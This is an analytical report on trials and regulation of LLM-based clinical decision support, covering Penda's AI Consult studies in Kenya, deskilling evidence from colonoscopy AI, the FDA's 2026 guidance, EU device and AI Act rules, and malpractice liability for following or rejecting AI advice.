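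Physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it. They found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without it and 29% with it. If these ratings are right, AI Consult reduced errors, but about half of the treatment plans written with it still had them.

The researchers randomly chose which clinicians got the software, but not which patients they saw, so the two groups of visits could differ. For example, clinics along Nairobi's Thika Road supplied 43% of the visits in the AI group and 34% in the group without it. Adjusting for differences such as clinic and age barely changed the results for diagnosis and treatment, so these differences were probably not a serious problem.

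A bigger problem is that from March, Penda also ran a campaign to get the AI group, but not the other group, to use the software. Colleagues coached the clinicians, managers tracked how often they left a red alert unresolved, and each clinician was told how they ranked against their peers. In February, before the campaign, treatment errors were 4% lower in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. The later reduction of 13% therefore reflects the combined effect of the software and the campaign, and some clinicians might have improved with coaching alone.

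OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis and the writing. Seven of the 18 authors work at OpenAI. The raters did not know who had used AI, which is a good safeguard against bias in the ratings, but not against bias in the choice of analyses or in how the paper presents them.

The raters also saw only the notes, which had become longer in the AI group (about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490). Readers can't easily tell from notes whether a clinician examined the patient better or just described the examination better. GPT-4.1's ratings of the notes showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because clinicians learned to write notes that an LLM rates highly, since AI Consult is itself an LLM that judges notes.

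Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, and fewer than 40% answered. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether patients later sought care elsewhere is also a poor measure of quality, because those who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Presumably many patients were satisfied because they had been hoping for medicine.

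### The randomised trial

The trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, used a stricter measure of how patients fared. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Patients joined between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which group a patient's clinician was in phoned the patients after three and 14 days.

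A treatment failure could be a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to a hospital or emergency department, or harm such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in. The physicians counted 102 failures among 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 among 4,654 without it (2.0%).

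The researchers' main result is an odds ratio, which is the odds of failure with AI Consult divided by the odds without it. When failures are this rare, it is almost the same as the ratio of the two risks. The raw figures give

odds ratio = (102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) = 1.08

which would mean slightly more failures with AI. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which would mean about 23% fewer.

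Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the mix of clinics is a likely cause. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 8.6% in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% and 13%. Such imbalances can easily arise when chance allocates 103 clinicians and not thousands of individual patients. If the AI group had more patients from clinics where failures are common anyway, its raw rate would be higher even if the software helped everywhere. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

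| Clinic | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Many failures | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |
| Few failures | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 7 of 1,000 (0.7%) |
| Both together | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 67 of 3,000 (2.2%) |

AI reduces failures by at least a quarter in each clinic, yet the overall failure rates are 2.0% and 2.2%, as in the trial. Differences between clinicians can have the same effect, for instance if a clinician who sees many very sick patients happens to be in the AI group.

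The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it compares patients of similar clinics and clinicians, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment is less convincing than one that also appears in the raw numbers. Michigan Public reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant, and doesn't mention that the AI group had slightly more failures before adjustment.

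Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI Consult prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer failures to one more. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. A halving now looks unlikely, because it lies just outside the main interval and at the edge of the interval from a second analysis (0.50 to 1.12). A reduction of a quarter is still quite possible, as is no effect.

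Even a small benefit could be worthwhile, since the LLM cost about four cents per patient. If it prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one would cost about $8, not counting the record system and the staff who maintain it.

The trial was too small to show much about rare, serious harm. In the AI group, 14 patients died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the control group, and reviewers linked none of these events to the software. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Mateen works for PATH, the health organisation that sponsored the trial, and hopes to introduce the tool in other countries. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had no part in it, but had given Penda computing credits and technical advice to develop AI Consult.

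A useful tool might have had little effect here for several reasons. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many patients in primary care have conditions that clear up without treatment. A child with a cold, for example, recovers whether or not the notes are complete. Penda's standards were also already fairly high, because it audits its clinicians regularly. The trial began only days after the 2025 study ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult a few weeks before. If they had learned from it, the two groups would have been more alike.

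### Whether better notes mean better care

The trial found clearer gains in the notes. The panel of family physicians rated 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (interval 1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness.

Differences in the treatment patients received were less clear. Among patients with a temperature of 38 °C or more, 76% in the AI group and 79% in the control group got antibiotics, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant differences in wrong malaria prescriptions or in how often clinicians started treatment for high blood pressure. Some of these groups were very small, with only about 30 malaria prescriptions in each arm. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, perhaps because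 clinicians chose cheaper ones. This saving was greater than the cost of the LLM.

A study in Nigeria gives a reason to be cautious about ratings of notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested a similar tool at two clinics in Kano and reported the results in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Community health workers, who have a three-year diploma, examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each. They then read an LLM's comments and could revise the plan. Afterwards, a doctor at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the health worker's first and final plans without knowing which was which.

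The health workers liked the advice and changed the drugs in their plans for 54% of patients. Three academic physicians who read only a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests didn't show a clear benefit either. The revised plans would have led to fewer negative malaria tests but more negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and they would not have detected significantly more cases of the three conditions.

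One likely reason is that a reader of the notes can judge only whether the plan fits what the health worker wrote down. If she never asked a feverish woman about pain on urinating, the notes may describe a convincing case of flu. The LLM and the academic reviewer then have no reason to suspect a urinary infection, but a doctor who learns of the pain by asking the woman does. This explains just part of the result, though, because the advice improved only slightly when the researchers gave the LLM the symptoms the doctor had recorded.

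The Nigerian result doesn't show that only the notes improved at Penda, because the health workers in Kano had different training and examined patients beyond their usual range, and matching the doctor's plan isn't the same as being right. But the studies at Penda had no doctor who examined the same patients, so nobody knows how much of the improvement in the notes reflects better decisions.

### Warnings that clinicians did not follow

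The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The family physicians considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

Most of these 716 unjustified responses must have been under-reliance. Clinicians fully followed 195 alerts, and the panel had doubts about 82. Even if the responses to all of those were unjustified, at least 439 would remain in which a clinician ignored sound advice, or followed only part of it, without good reason. At Penda, the clinician's final say kept good advice from being used much more often than it protected against bad advice, which is the usual argument for it.

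The panel may have been too strict. It worked from records, while the clinician could see the patient and may have had a reason she didn't write down. Some alerts also didn't fit the patient's situation. In Korom and colleagues' survey, one clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. A clinician who followed the important part of an alert but omitted a minor step may also count among the unjustified cases.

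The timing of warnings also matters. While developing the software, Penda found that clinicians were uncomfortable reversing a plan they had already explained to the patient. Some wrote their notes only after the patient had gone to collect the drugs, when a warning was of little use. Penda therefore moved the checks earlier in the visit and coached clinicians to write their notes as they went.

A patient can die when a warning goes unheeded. During the first weeks of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the alerts did not yet appear reliably. The software had also produced red alerts for a young adult with chest pain who died in the other group, where clinicians weren't shown the alerts so that researchers could compare the two groups.

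Clinicians in these clinics also made the opposite mistake of following potentially harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had an earlier version of AI Consult that worked only if they pressed a button. They changed nothing in response to the advice in 62% of visits. But they adopted all or part of it in 67 of the 115 visits (7.8% of the total) where it was potentially harmful. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

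By contrast, the advice led clinicians to reduce or remove a risk in their own notes in only 118 (18%) of the 666 visits where reviewers saw one, while they took up 58% of the harmful recommendations. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some advice may not have addressed the risk, and adding a drug the software suggests may be easier than repeating an examination. Still, the clinicians were clearly not just wary of all advice, good or bad. The health workers in Kano were no better at choosing which advice to follow. They followed about a third of the recommendations, and these brought their plan closer to the doctor's only slightly more often than expected by chance.

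Under-reliance is hard to fix without also encouraging clinicians to follow bad advice. Penda's campaign in 2025 aimed to lower the share of visits that ended with an alert still red. That share fell from between 35% and 40% to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. But a clinician who rightly rejects a wrong alert makes her own figure worse, so the campaign also gave her a reason to accept it. If about 4% of red alerts are unsafe, as in the trial, the benefit probably outweighs this risk. The case for such a campaign would have been weaker with the 2024 version.

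Green ticks carry a different risk, because they can reassure a clinician who has made a mistake. Korom and colleagues compared the final colour with the physicians' ratings:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours are informative, but the physicians judged that a third of the treatment plans with a green tick still had an error. The review of 1,000 red alerts could not detect such cases because it covered only problems the software had flagged.

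### Learning and losing skill

In the 2025 study, clinicians who received AI Consult's alerts needed fewer of them over time. At the start, the software's first response to at least one part of the visit was red in 45% of the AI group's visits. By the end, this had fallen to 35%, while in the group without alerts it stayed between 45% and 50%. Because the first response comes before the clinician has had any advice on that part of the visit, Korom and colleagues conclude that the software taught clinicians to avoid common mistakes.

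The comparison with the other group makes it unlikely that a change in patients or in the software caused the fall. But clinicians may have learned what to enter to avoid alerts. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert, for example, so a clinician could avoid many alerts by always entering a temperature and a pulse, which is a good habit but not an improvement in diagnosis. The campaign may also have taught them something. Clinicians still had AI Consult, so the study can't show how they would have worked without it.

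The best-known evidence on that question comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Image-recognition software can mark suspicious spots on the video. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before and after its introduction.

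The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about one patient in 17 whose adenoma the doctors would previously have found. They may have become less attentive because they were used to the software pointing things out.

The main criticism is that the study was not randomised. The patients who had a colonoscopy without AI after its introduction may have differed in their risk of adenomas from those before it. If doctors tended to use the software for patients at higher risk, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but because they compared three months before the introduction with three months after, seasonal changes or an unrelated trend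 could also explain it.

A newer Norwegian study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without software, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before | With software | After its removal |
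|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards they seemed to keep some of the gain, but this remaining gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' performance did not change significantly. The results make a decline as large as the Polish one unlikely in these doctors, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The doctors used the software for only 69 to 312 colonoscopies each, and three of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 after its removal.

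A small Polish study suggests that training with computer-aided detection has a lasting benefit for beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later colonoscopies of six doctors and found better quality measures among those who had trained with the software. With only six doctors, a couple of talented trainees could explain the difference.

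All three studies concern detecting something in an image, so they may be a poor guide to the effects of advice from an LLM. A box around a polyp shows the doctor where to look without explaining why, whereas an LLM's alert that a baby's heart rate is too high for a simple cold gives the doctor a reason to remember for the next baby. But an LLM can also do more of the doctor's thinking. A doctor using colonoscopy software still has to move the camera and inspect the bowel, while a resident can paste a case into an LLM and get a list of diagnoses before thinking of any.

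There is little evidence about trainees, although residents and fellows ask more than a quarter of the questions that physicians send to OpenEvidence. *Augmentation or erosion*, which appeared in October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study of experienced doctors. The rheumatology students who diagnosed rare diseases much better with an LLM could use it during the test, so their scores don't show what they would remember a month later. Unlike an experienced doctor, a resident may also never learn a skill if software has always supplied it.

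Penda could test for this fairly easily, because AI Consult can run without showing its alerts. It could hide the alerts from experienced users for a few weeks, with a doctor available to step in when one was red, and count how often their first attempt triggered a red alert. A rate that stayed near 35% would suggest that they had learned something, while a return to 45% would suggest that they had depended on the reminders.

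## The FDA guidance of 2026 and European certification

In the United States, software that advises doctors is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, one of which is that doctors can check the basis of its advice for themselves. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) slightly relaxed its interpretation of these criteria but kept that condition. The European Union has no equivalent exemption, and Prof. Valmed, the medical LLM from one of the rheumatology trials, has been certified there.

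### The four criteria

Makers of medical devices often need the FDA's clearance or approval before they can sell them. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software from the legal definition of a device. Decision support falls outside the definition if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment that monitors the body.
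2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, clinical studies or guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, not patients, with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and does not intend her to rely primarily on any of them when she diagnoses or treats an individual patient.

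The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A program that reads an electrocardiogram (ECG) trace is a device, but one that uses a cardiologist's written report of the trace may not be. Similarly, a single blood sugar result from a laboratory is medical information, while the readings of a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern.

The fourth criterion concerns what the software shows the doctor. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcription of the FDA's current text, the agency recommends that makers explain in plain language who the software is for, what information it needs, and how they developed and tested it. The software should also show relevant unknowns for each patient, such as a missing test result. Makers may take a different approach if it lets doctors review the basis for the advice.

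This criterion depends on what the maker intends, so a tool could meet it even if most doctors who used it never opened a source. The FDA can ask for usability tests if it doubts that a product qualifies. But at an online town hall for industry in March, published as *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said the agency had no specific recommendations on what such tests should look like.

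### What changed in January 2026

The criteria have not changed since 2016, but the FDA has revised its guidance on how it interprets them. The agency issued a final version in September 2022, replaced it with a new version on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a small correction on 29 January.

The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. According to the law firm Covington, the 2022 guidance seemed to require software to provide a list of options even when only one made medical sense. The FDA now says it "does not intend to enforce" the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

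Law firms describe this change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* says that software with a single recommendation can now be "non-device" software. Covington says the FDA still interprets the law the same way and has only decided not to enforce it in these cases. The officials at the town hall confirmed Covington's account when they said that such software still fails the third criterion. The difference matters to a company because the FDA can reverse its enforcement decision by revising the guidance again, while only Congress can change the exemption itself.

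The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", which is a particular problem for an LLM that answers any question. For syphilis in pregnancy, penicillin is the only treatment that guidelines recommend, so a single recommendation is acceptable. For high blood pressure there are several reasonable drugs, and a tool that names only one would fail the third criterion. Whether the same product qualifies for the FDA's tolerance could therefore change from one answer to the next.

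The second change concerns urgent decisions. In 2022 the FDA held that software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. It now considers urgency under the fourth criterion instead, reasoning that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The 6 January version still contained a line applying the old rule. National Law Review suspected this was an oversight, and the 29 January correction removed the line.

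In practice, software for urgent decisions remains a device. A program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit from the new tolerance, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours cannot. The FDA has not said exactly where the line is. An official said at the town hall that software warning of harm within 24 hours does not always fail the fourth criterion.

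Law firms disagree most plainly about automation bias. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) says the new guidance "removes the discussion about automation bias". JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* also reports that the FDA removed this discussion, along with the one on urgent decisions, and concludes that more software can now avoid regulation. Cooley says the FDA moved its mention of automation bias to the fourth criterion.

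The FDA's slides for the town hall (2026) confirm Cooley's reading. Under the fourth criterion, they repeat the guidance's definition of automation bias as "the propensity of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system". According to the FDA, this bias can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or to commit an error of omission, "failing to act because of not being prompted to do so". The FDA adds that the bias increases in urgent situations because "there is not sufficient time for the user to adequately consider other information". The firms that reported a removal may have looked only at the third criterion, where the passage used to be.

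The FDA therefore still considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. A company that relied on the other reading could sell an unauthorised device. But Cooley's complaint about the evidence is fair, because the only source the FDA cites on automation bias is a 2004 aerospace conference paper. The Lahore trials would have been more relevant.

In the new guidance, the FDA also asks makers to avoid "information overload" and put the details that matter most for the decision first. This addition is sensible for tools that attach dozens of references to an answer.

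### A literature tool and a sepsis alarm

The criteria are easier to understand when applied to a literature tool like OpenEvidence and to a hospital program that monitors patients' records and sounds an alarm at signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Criterion | Literature tool | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Met if it works only from text and single test results | Not met if it analyses hourly measurements |
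| Medical information | Met if it uses accepted sources, such as guidelines and published studies | Met for single test results, not for patterns |
| Recommendations to a professional | Met if it offers options | Not met, because it gives a specific diagnosis |
| Independent review | Depends on what the doctor can see | Not met, because there is too little time |

The FDA gives the sepsis alarm as an example of a device. The alarm's maker cannot avoid this classification by displaying the reasons for each alarm, because the nurse or doctor has to act before she can study them.

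Some alerts don't count as devices, though. A warning that two drugs interact can be exempt, as can a reminder that a diabetic patient is due for a blood test. The FDA can assess different functions of one product separately. If Penda's clinics were in the US, AI Consult would probably include both exempt and device functions. A reminder to order a routine test might be exempt, while an alert to give an infant oxygen would probably be a device function.

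The literature tool is harder to classify. The FDA lists software that matches a patient's details to peer-reviewed papers among its examples of exempt products, provided that it also meets the fourth criterion. Two further examples in Innolitics' transcription show how much can depend on the sources. Both programs rank drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for results that fit the patient:

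- The first ranks cancer drugs. It identifies the full reports of the studies, summarises how strong each one is, and shows which studies best match the patient. It also displays the warnings from the drugs' labels. This program is exempt.
- The second ranks treatments for depression. It doesn't make the full reports available, show which studies best match the patient or display the warnings. This program is a device.

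A literature tool could resemble either program, depending on the question. If it cites an open-access trial and explains how the patient compares with those in the trial, it is close to the cancer program. If it had access only to the abstract of a paper that the doctor can't open, it is closer to the depression program. The FDA has not published a decision that settles how it would treat a tool that does both.

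For the 78-year-old woman who needs apixaban, an answer that follows the FDA's recommendations would link to the US label, list the three conditions for halving the dose, and show that she meets only one of them. If the doctor hadn't entered her weight, the answer would list it as missing. With this information, the doctor could check the dose in less than a minute.

Showing how an LLM reached a conclusion is much harder when the conclusion isn't a simple rule. In another of the FDA's examples, a program suggests what to do after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases. The FDA considers it a device, partly because the doctor cannot see which variables most influenced the suggestion. An LLM can write an explanation of its answer, but the explanation may not describe how it reached that answer.

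The guidance contains almost nothing about LLMs and, as Covington points out, doesn't address chatbots for clinicians. When asked about LLMs at the town hall, an official said only that an LLM may meet the fourth criterion if it "can sufficiently enable" a professional to review the basis for its recommendations.

### Whether visible sources leave the decision with the doctor

The fourth criterion justifies leaving a tool unregulated only if the doctor actually acts as a check on it. The reasoning has four steps, each weaker than it looks: the tool shows its sources, so the doctor can check the advice, so she will check it, so she makes the decision.

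Tools like OpenEvidence show their sources, so a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation. But they don't show which papers they missed or which treatments they left out, so the doctor can't review those omissions.

A doctor needs access, time and training to check the sources. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA assumes that the user has "sufficient time and training" to understand the underlying guidelines or studies. A cardiologist who asks about a heart drug probably does, but a surgeon who asks about Parkinson's disease may not.

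Doctors also have little time to check references. Even at one minute each, the average OpenEvidence user would need almost 22 hours a month to check them all.

The evidence that doctors will check the sources is even weaker. Most of the doctors NBC News interviewed open them only when an answer surprises them. A tool can qualify under the law without any data on how often its users check.

The last step fails even when doctors read the sources. In the CORA study, most physicians who had been right switched to a wrong answer when a cited passage seemed to support it. They chose the final answer themselves, but it is hard to say that a doctor who gives up a correct plan because of the tool's advice didn't "rely primarily" on it.

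A defender of the rule could reply that doctors have always used textbooks without checking the references, and that nobody wants the FDA to approve textbooks. The rule also lets companies add new studies without asking the agency's permission each time, so doctors can get current information sooner. Drug interaction warnings and searchable guidelines fit the rule well, because they usually repeat information that experts have already reviewed.

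The comparison with textbooks is weaker for LLMs. An editor has read a textbook's paragraph on apixaban, thousands of doctors use the same paragraph, and any of them can report a mistake. An LLM writes a new answer to each question, so the doctor who asked may be the only person who reads it. It is therefore more important that she check the answer than that a textbook's reader check the textbook, although the tool's fluent summary gives her less reason to do so.

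The FDA could make the criterion more meaningful by asking for evidence that doctors notice errors. A company could give specialists and doctors from other fields 20 answers, including five that misstate their sources and five that omit a necessary treatment, and count how many of each kind each group catches. If the doctors caught the misstated sources but missed the omissions, the company would know that they needed more than links to the sources.

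### Later steps at the FDA

The FDA has since started to consider how it should regulate devices based on generative AI, which includes LLMs. It announced a discussion paper on 18 August 2026, in a press release by FDA (2026), and asked for comments by 19 October. By early November, patients, healthcare providers and companies had sent hundreds, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

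*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not change any rules, and the FDA says on its web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. But according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Rick Abramson, director of the agency's Digital Health Center of Excellence, told the news site STAT that the goal is "formal policy guidance". For now, a literature tool must still meet the January criteria to avoid regulation.

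The FDA proposes to assess risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do to someone who relies on it. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* contrasts a risk score for future heart problems with an instruction to go to an emergency department. The FDA acknowledges that the difference between informing and directing may be gradual. A chatbot might start by listing options and, after five follow-up questions, be telling the doctor what to do.

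It also asks about functions for generalists as opposed to specialists. Distinguishing between them could address a weakness of the current rule, which groups nurses, surgeons and neurologists together as health professionals, although their ability to judge an answer about Parkinson's disease differs greatly.

The FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" to evaluating such devices before sale, inspired by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The software would first be tested on its medical knowledge, safety and communication, and the maker would then confirm the results with clinical evidence.

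This seems to suit software that answers open-ended questions better than a test of one narrow function would. But general models already do extremely well on examination questions, and doctors with good software don't always make good decisions. If the clinical evidence covered only the software's answers and not what doctors did with them, the evaluation would miss both overreliance and underreliance.

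### Prof. Valmed in Europe

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that gives doctors information for diagnosing or treating individual patients is generally a medical device. An independent body must usually assess it before the maker can attach the CE mark, which allows its sale. Showing the sources to the doctor doesn't exempt the software.

Prof. Valmed received its CE mark in March 2025. Lawyer Vera Roedel and neuroimmunologist Heinz Wiendl founded it as a "copilot" that assists doctors without replacing them. Johannes Knitza and colleagues then tested it with 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway, as MedPage Today reports. They randomly assigned half to use Prof. Valmed and half to work as usual. Each physician diagnosed three rare conditions from published case reports, such as Cogan syndrome, which inflames the eyes and inner ears. The researchers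 also tested Prof. Valmed alone.

| Measure | Physicians with Prof. Valmed | Physicians without it | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest diagnosis correct | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| One of up to three diagnoses correct | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | not reported |

Neither difference in accuracy between the two groups of physicians was statistically significant. Saving nearly two minutes per case is valuable if the diagnoses are equally good. But accuracy was low in both groups, and doctors who reach a wrong diagnosis twice as fast may be ending their search for the right one sooner.

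Physicians in the Prof. Valmed group listed the correct diagnosis first in 22% of cases before using the software and in 33% with it. Physicians in the control group reached 35% with their usual resources, so the software was faster but no more accurate. Without a control group, the rise from 22% to 33% would have looked like a clear success.

The physicians' confidence rose more than their accuracy. Their average confidence rating was 39% before they used the software and 57% afterwards, and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 17 to 24 percentage points. Knitza and colleagues found signs of substantial overreliance, while under-reliance was uncommon. In the table, physicians with Prof. Valmed scored almost the same as the software alone, which is what one would expect if most of them adopted its suggestions, though it could be a coincidence.

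The trial is reported in a preprint and used only three cases, so one unusually hard case could have lowered all the scores. Only about a quarter of the participants were rheumatologists. The result may therefore be a poor guide to how Prof. Valmed performs with common diseases or when specialists use it. But it does show that a certified tool can make doctors more confident without changing their diagnostic accuracy. Certification gives some assurance about the product, but a separate trial is needed to find out whether doctors make better decisions with it.

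### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will add a duty that directly addresses overreliance. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions.

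Under the AI Act, AI software is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment, as such decision support usually does. Under the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, the high-risk duties apply to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Until then, device makers must follow the existing device rules but not Article 14 of the AI Act.

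Article 14 goes further than the fourth US criterion in requiring companies to provide for human oversight in addition to certification. Under the US criterion, a company can use the doctor's ability to check the software's advice as a reason to avoid device regulation. But both rules mainly concern what the design allows the doctor to do, and neither sets a minimum share of errors that doctors must catch.

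Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, since planted errors lowered scores in the first Lahore trial despite the physicians' training. Making mistakes easier to fix may be a more practical place to start. In the Prof. Valmed trial, about two thirds of users called the software trustworthy, but only 36% said it was easy to fix mistakes when using it. A maker could work on this well before 2028, for example by letting doctors correct a wrong detail in the case and immediately see how the diagnosis changes.

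## Negligence law and mock juries: who answers for wrong advice

When a patient is harmed, negligence law usually determines who pays. If the tool only gives advice, the main defendant is the doctor or the hospital that employs her. In experiments, people tended to judge doctors more harshly for rejecting an AI's advice than for following it, especially when the advice was standard care. There is hardly any case law on LLMs yet. Doctors' organisations want developers and hospitals to bear more of the liability.

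### What a patient has to prove

Suppose a tool misstates the US label for apixaban. The woman with weak kidneys gets half the dose she should have had, and she has a stroke. If she sues her doctor, she has to prove four things:

1. The doctor owed her a duty of care, which is clear because she was his patient.
2. He breached it, because a reasonably competent doctor would have prescribed the full dose.
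3. The breach caused the stroke.
4. The stroke harmed her.

She could fail on causation even if the mistake is obvious. If 2% of patients like her had a stroke on the full dose and 3% on the half dose, then

probability that the lower dose caused her stroke = (3 − 2) / 3 = 33%

Courts usually require a probability of more than 50% that the error caused the harm, so the error would have to more than double the patient's risk. Bad advice that slightly raises the risk for thousands of patients can therefore do a lot of harm without leading to any successful claims.

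A doctor cannot answer a claim of breach of duty merely by saying that he followed a tool. In England, courts apply the *Bolam* test, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, and *Bolitho*, which adds that their opinion must be logical. An LLM's answer is not a body of medical opinion, though a guideline it cites may well represent one. *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*, from NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, confirms that these cases still govern claims involving AI, but notes that no relevant case law has yet clarified the standard of care for AI tools.

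The patient could also sue the developer, but that is harder. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* explains the learned intermediary doctrine, a rule in US courts. A drug company that adequately warns the prescribing doctor has met its duty to warn the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can pass the warning on. The same rule may protect the developer of a tool that advises the doctor, but only against claims of failure to warn. Disclaimers like OpenEvidence's, which says that it is no substitute for professional judgement, also help a developer argue that the decision was the doctor's.

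NHS Resolution considers claims against the treating NHS organisation "far more likely" than claims against developers. English hospital doctors therefore seldom pay personally, while American doctors often have to defend claims in their own name.

### One case, four outcomes

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked through what could happen when an AI advises on a cancer drug. In the version that later experiments used, a woman has ovarian cancer and the standard dose is 900 mg every three weeks, but the AI recommends 4,500 mg for her. Suppose one of these doses is right for her and the other will harm her. There are four possible outcomes:

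1. The AI is right and the doctor follows it. The patient does well and has no reason to sue.
2. The AI is right and the doctor rejects it. The standard dose harms her, but the doctor is probably not liable, because he gave standard care.
3. The AI is wrong and the doctor follows it. The high dose harms her, and he is probably liable.
4. The AI is wrong and the doctor rejects it. She does well.

If the AI recommends the standard dose instead, the doctor is probably liable for rejecting that advice if it was right, but not for following it if it was wrong. So the standard dose is the safest choice for the doctor, whatever the AI recommends. Price and colleagues therefore concluded that the "safest" way to use medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool", according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. But a doctor who uses AI only to confirm his plans gains nothing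 when the AI's advice is better than the guideline's.

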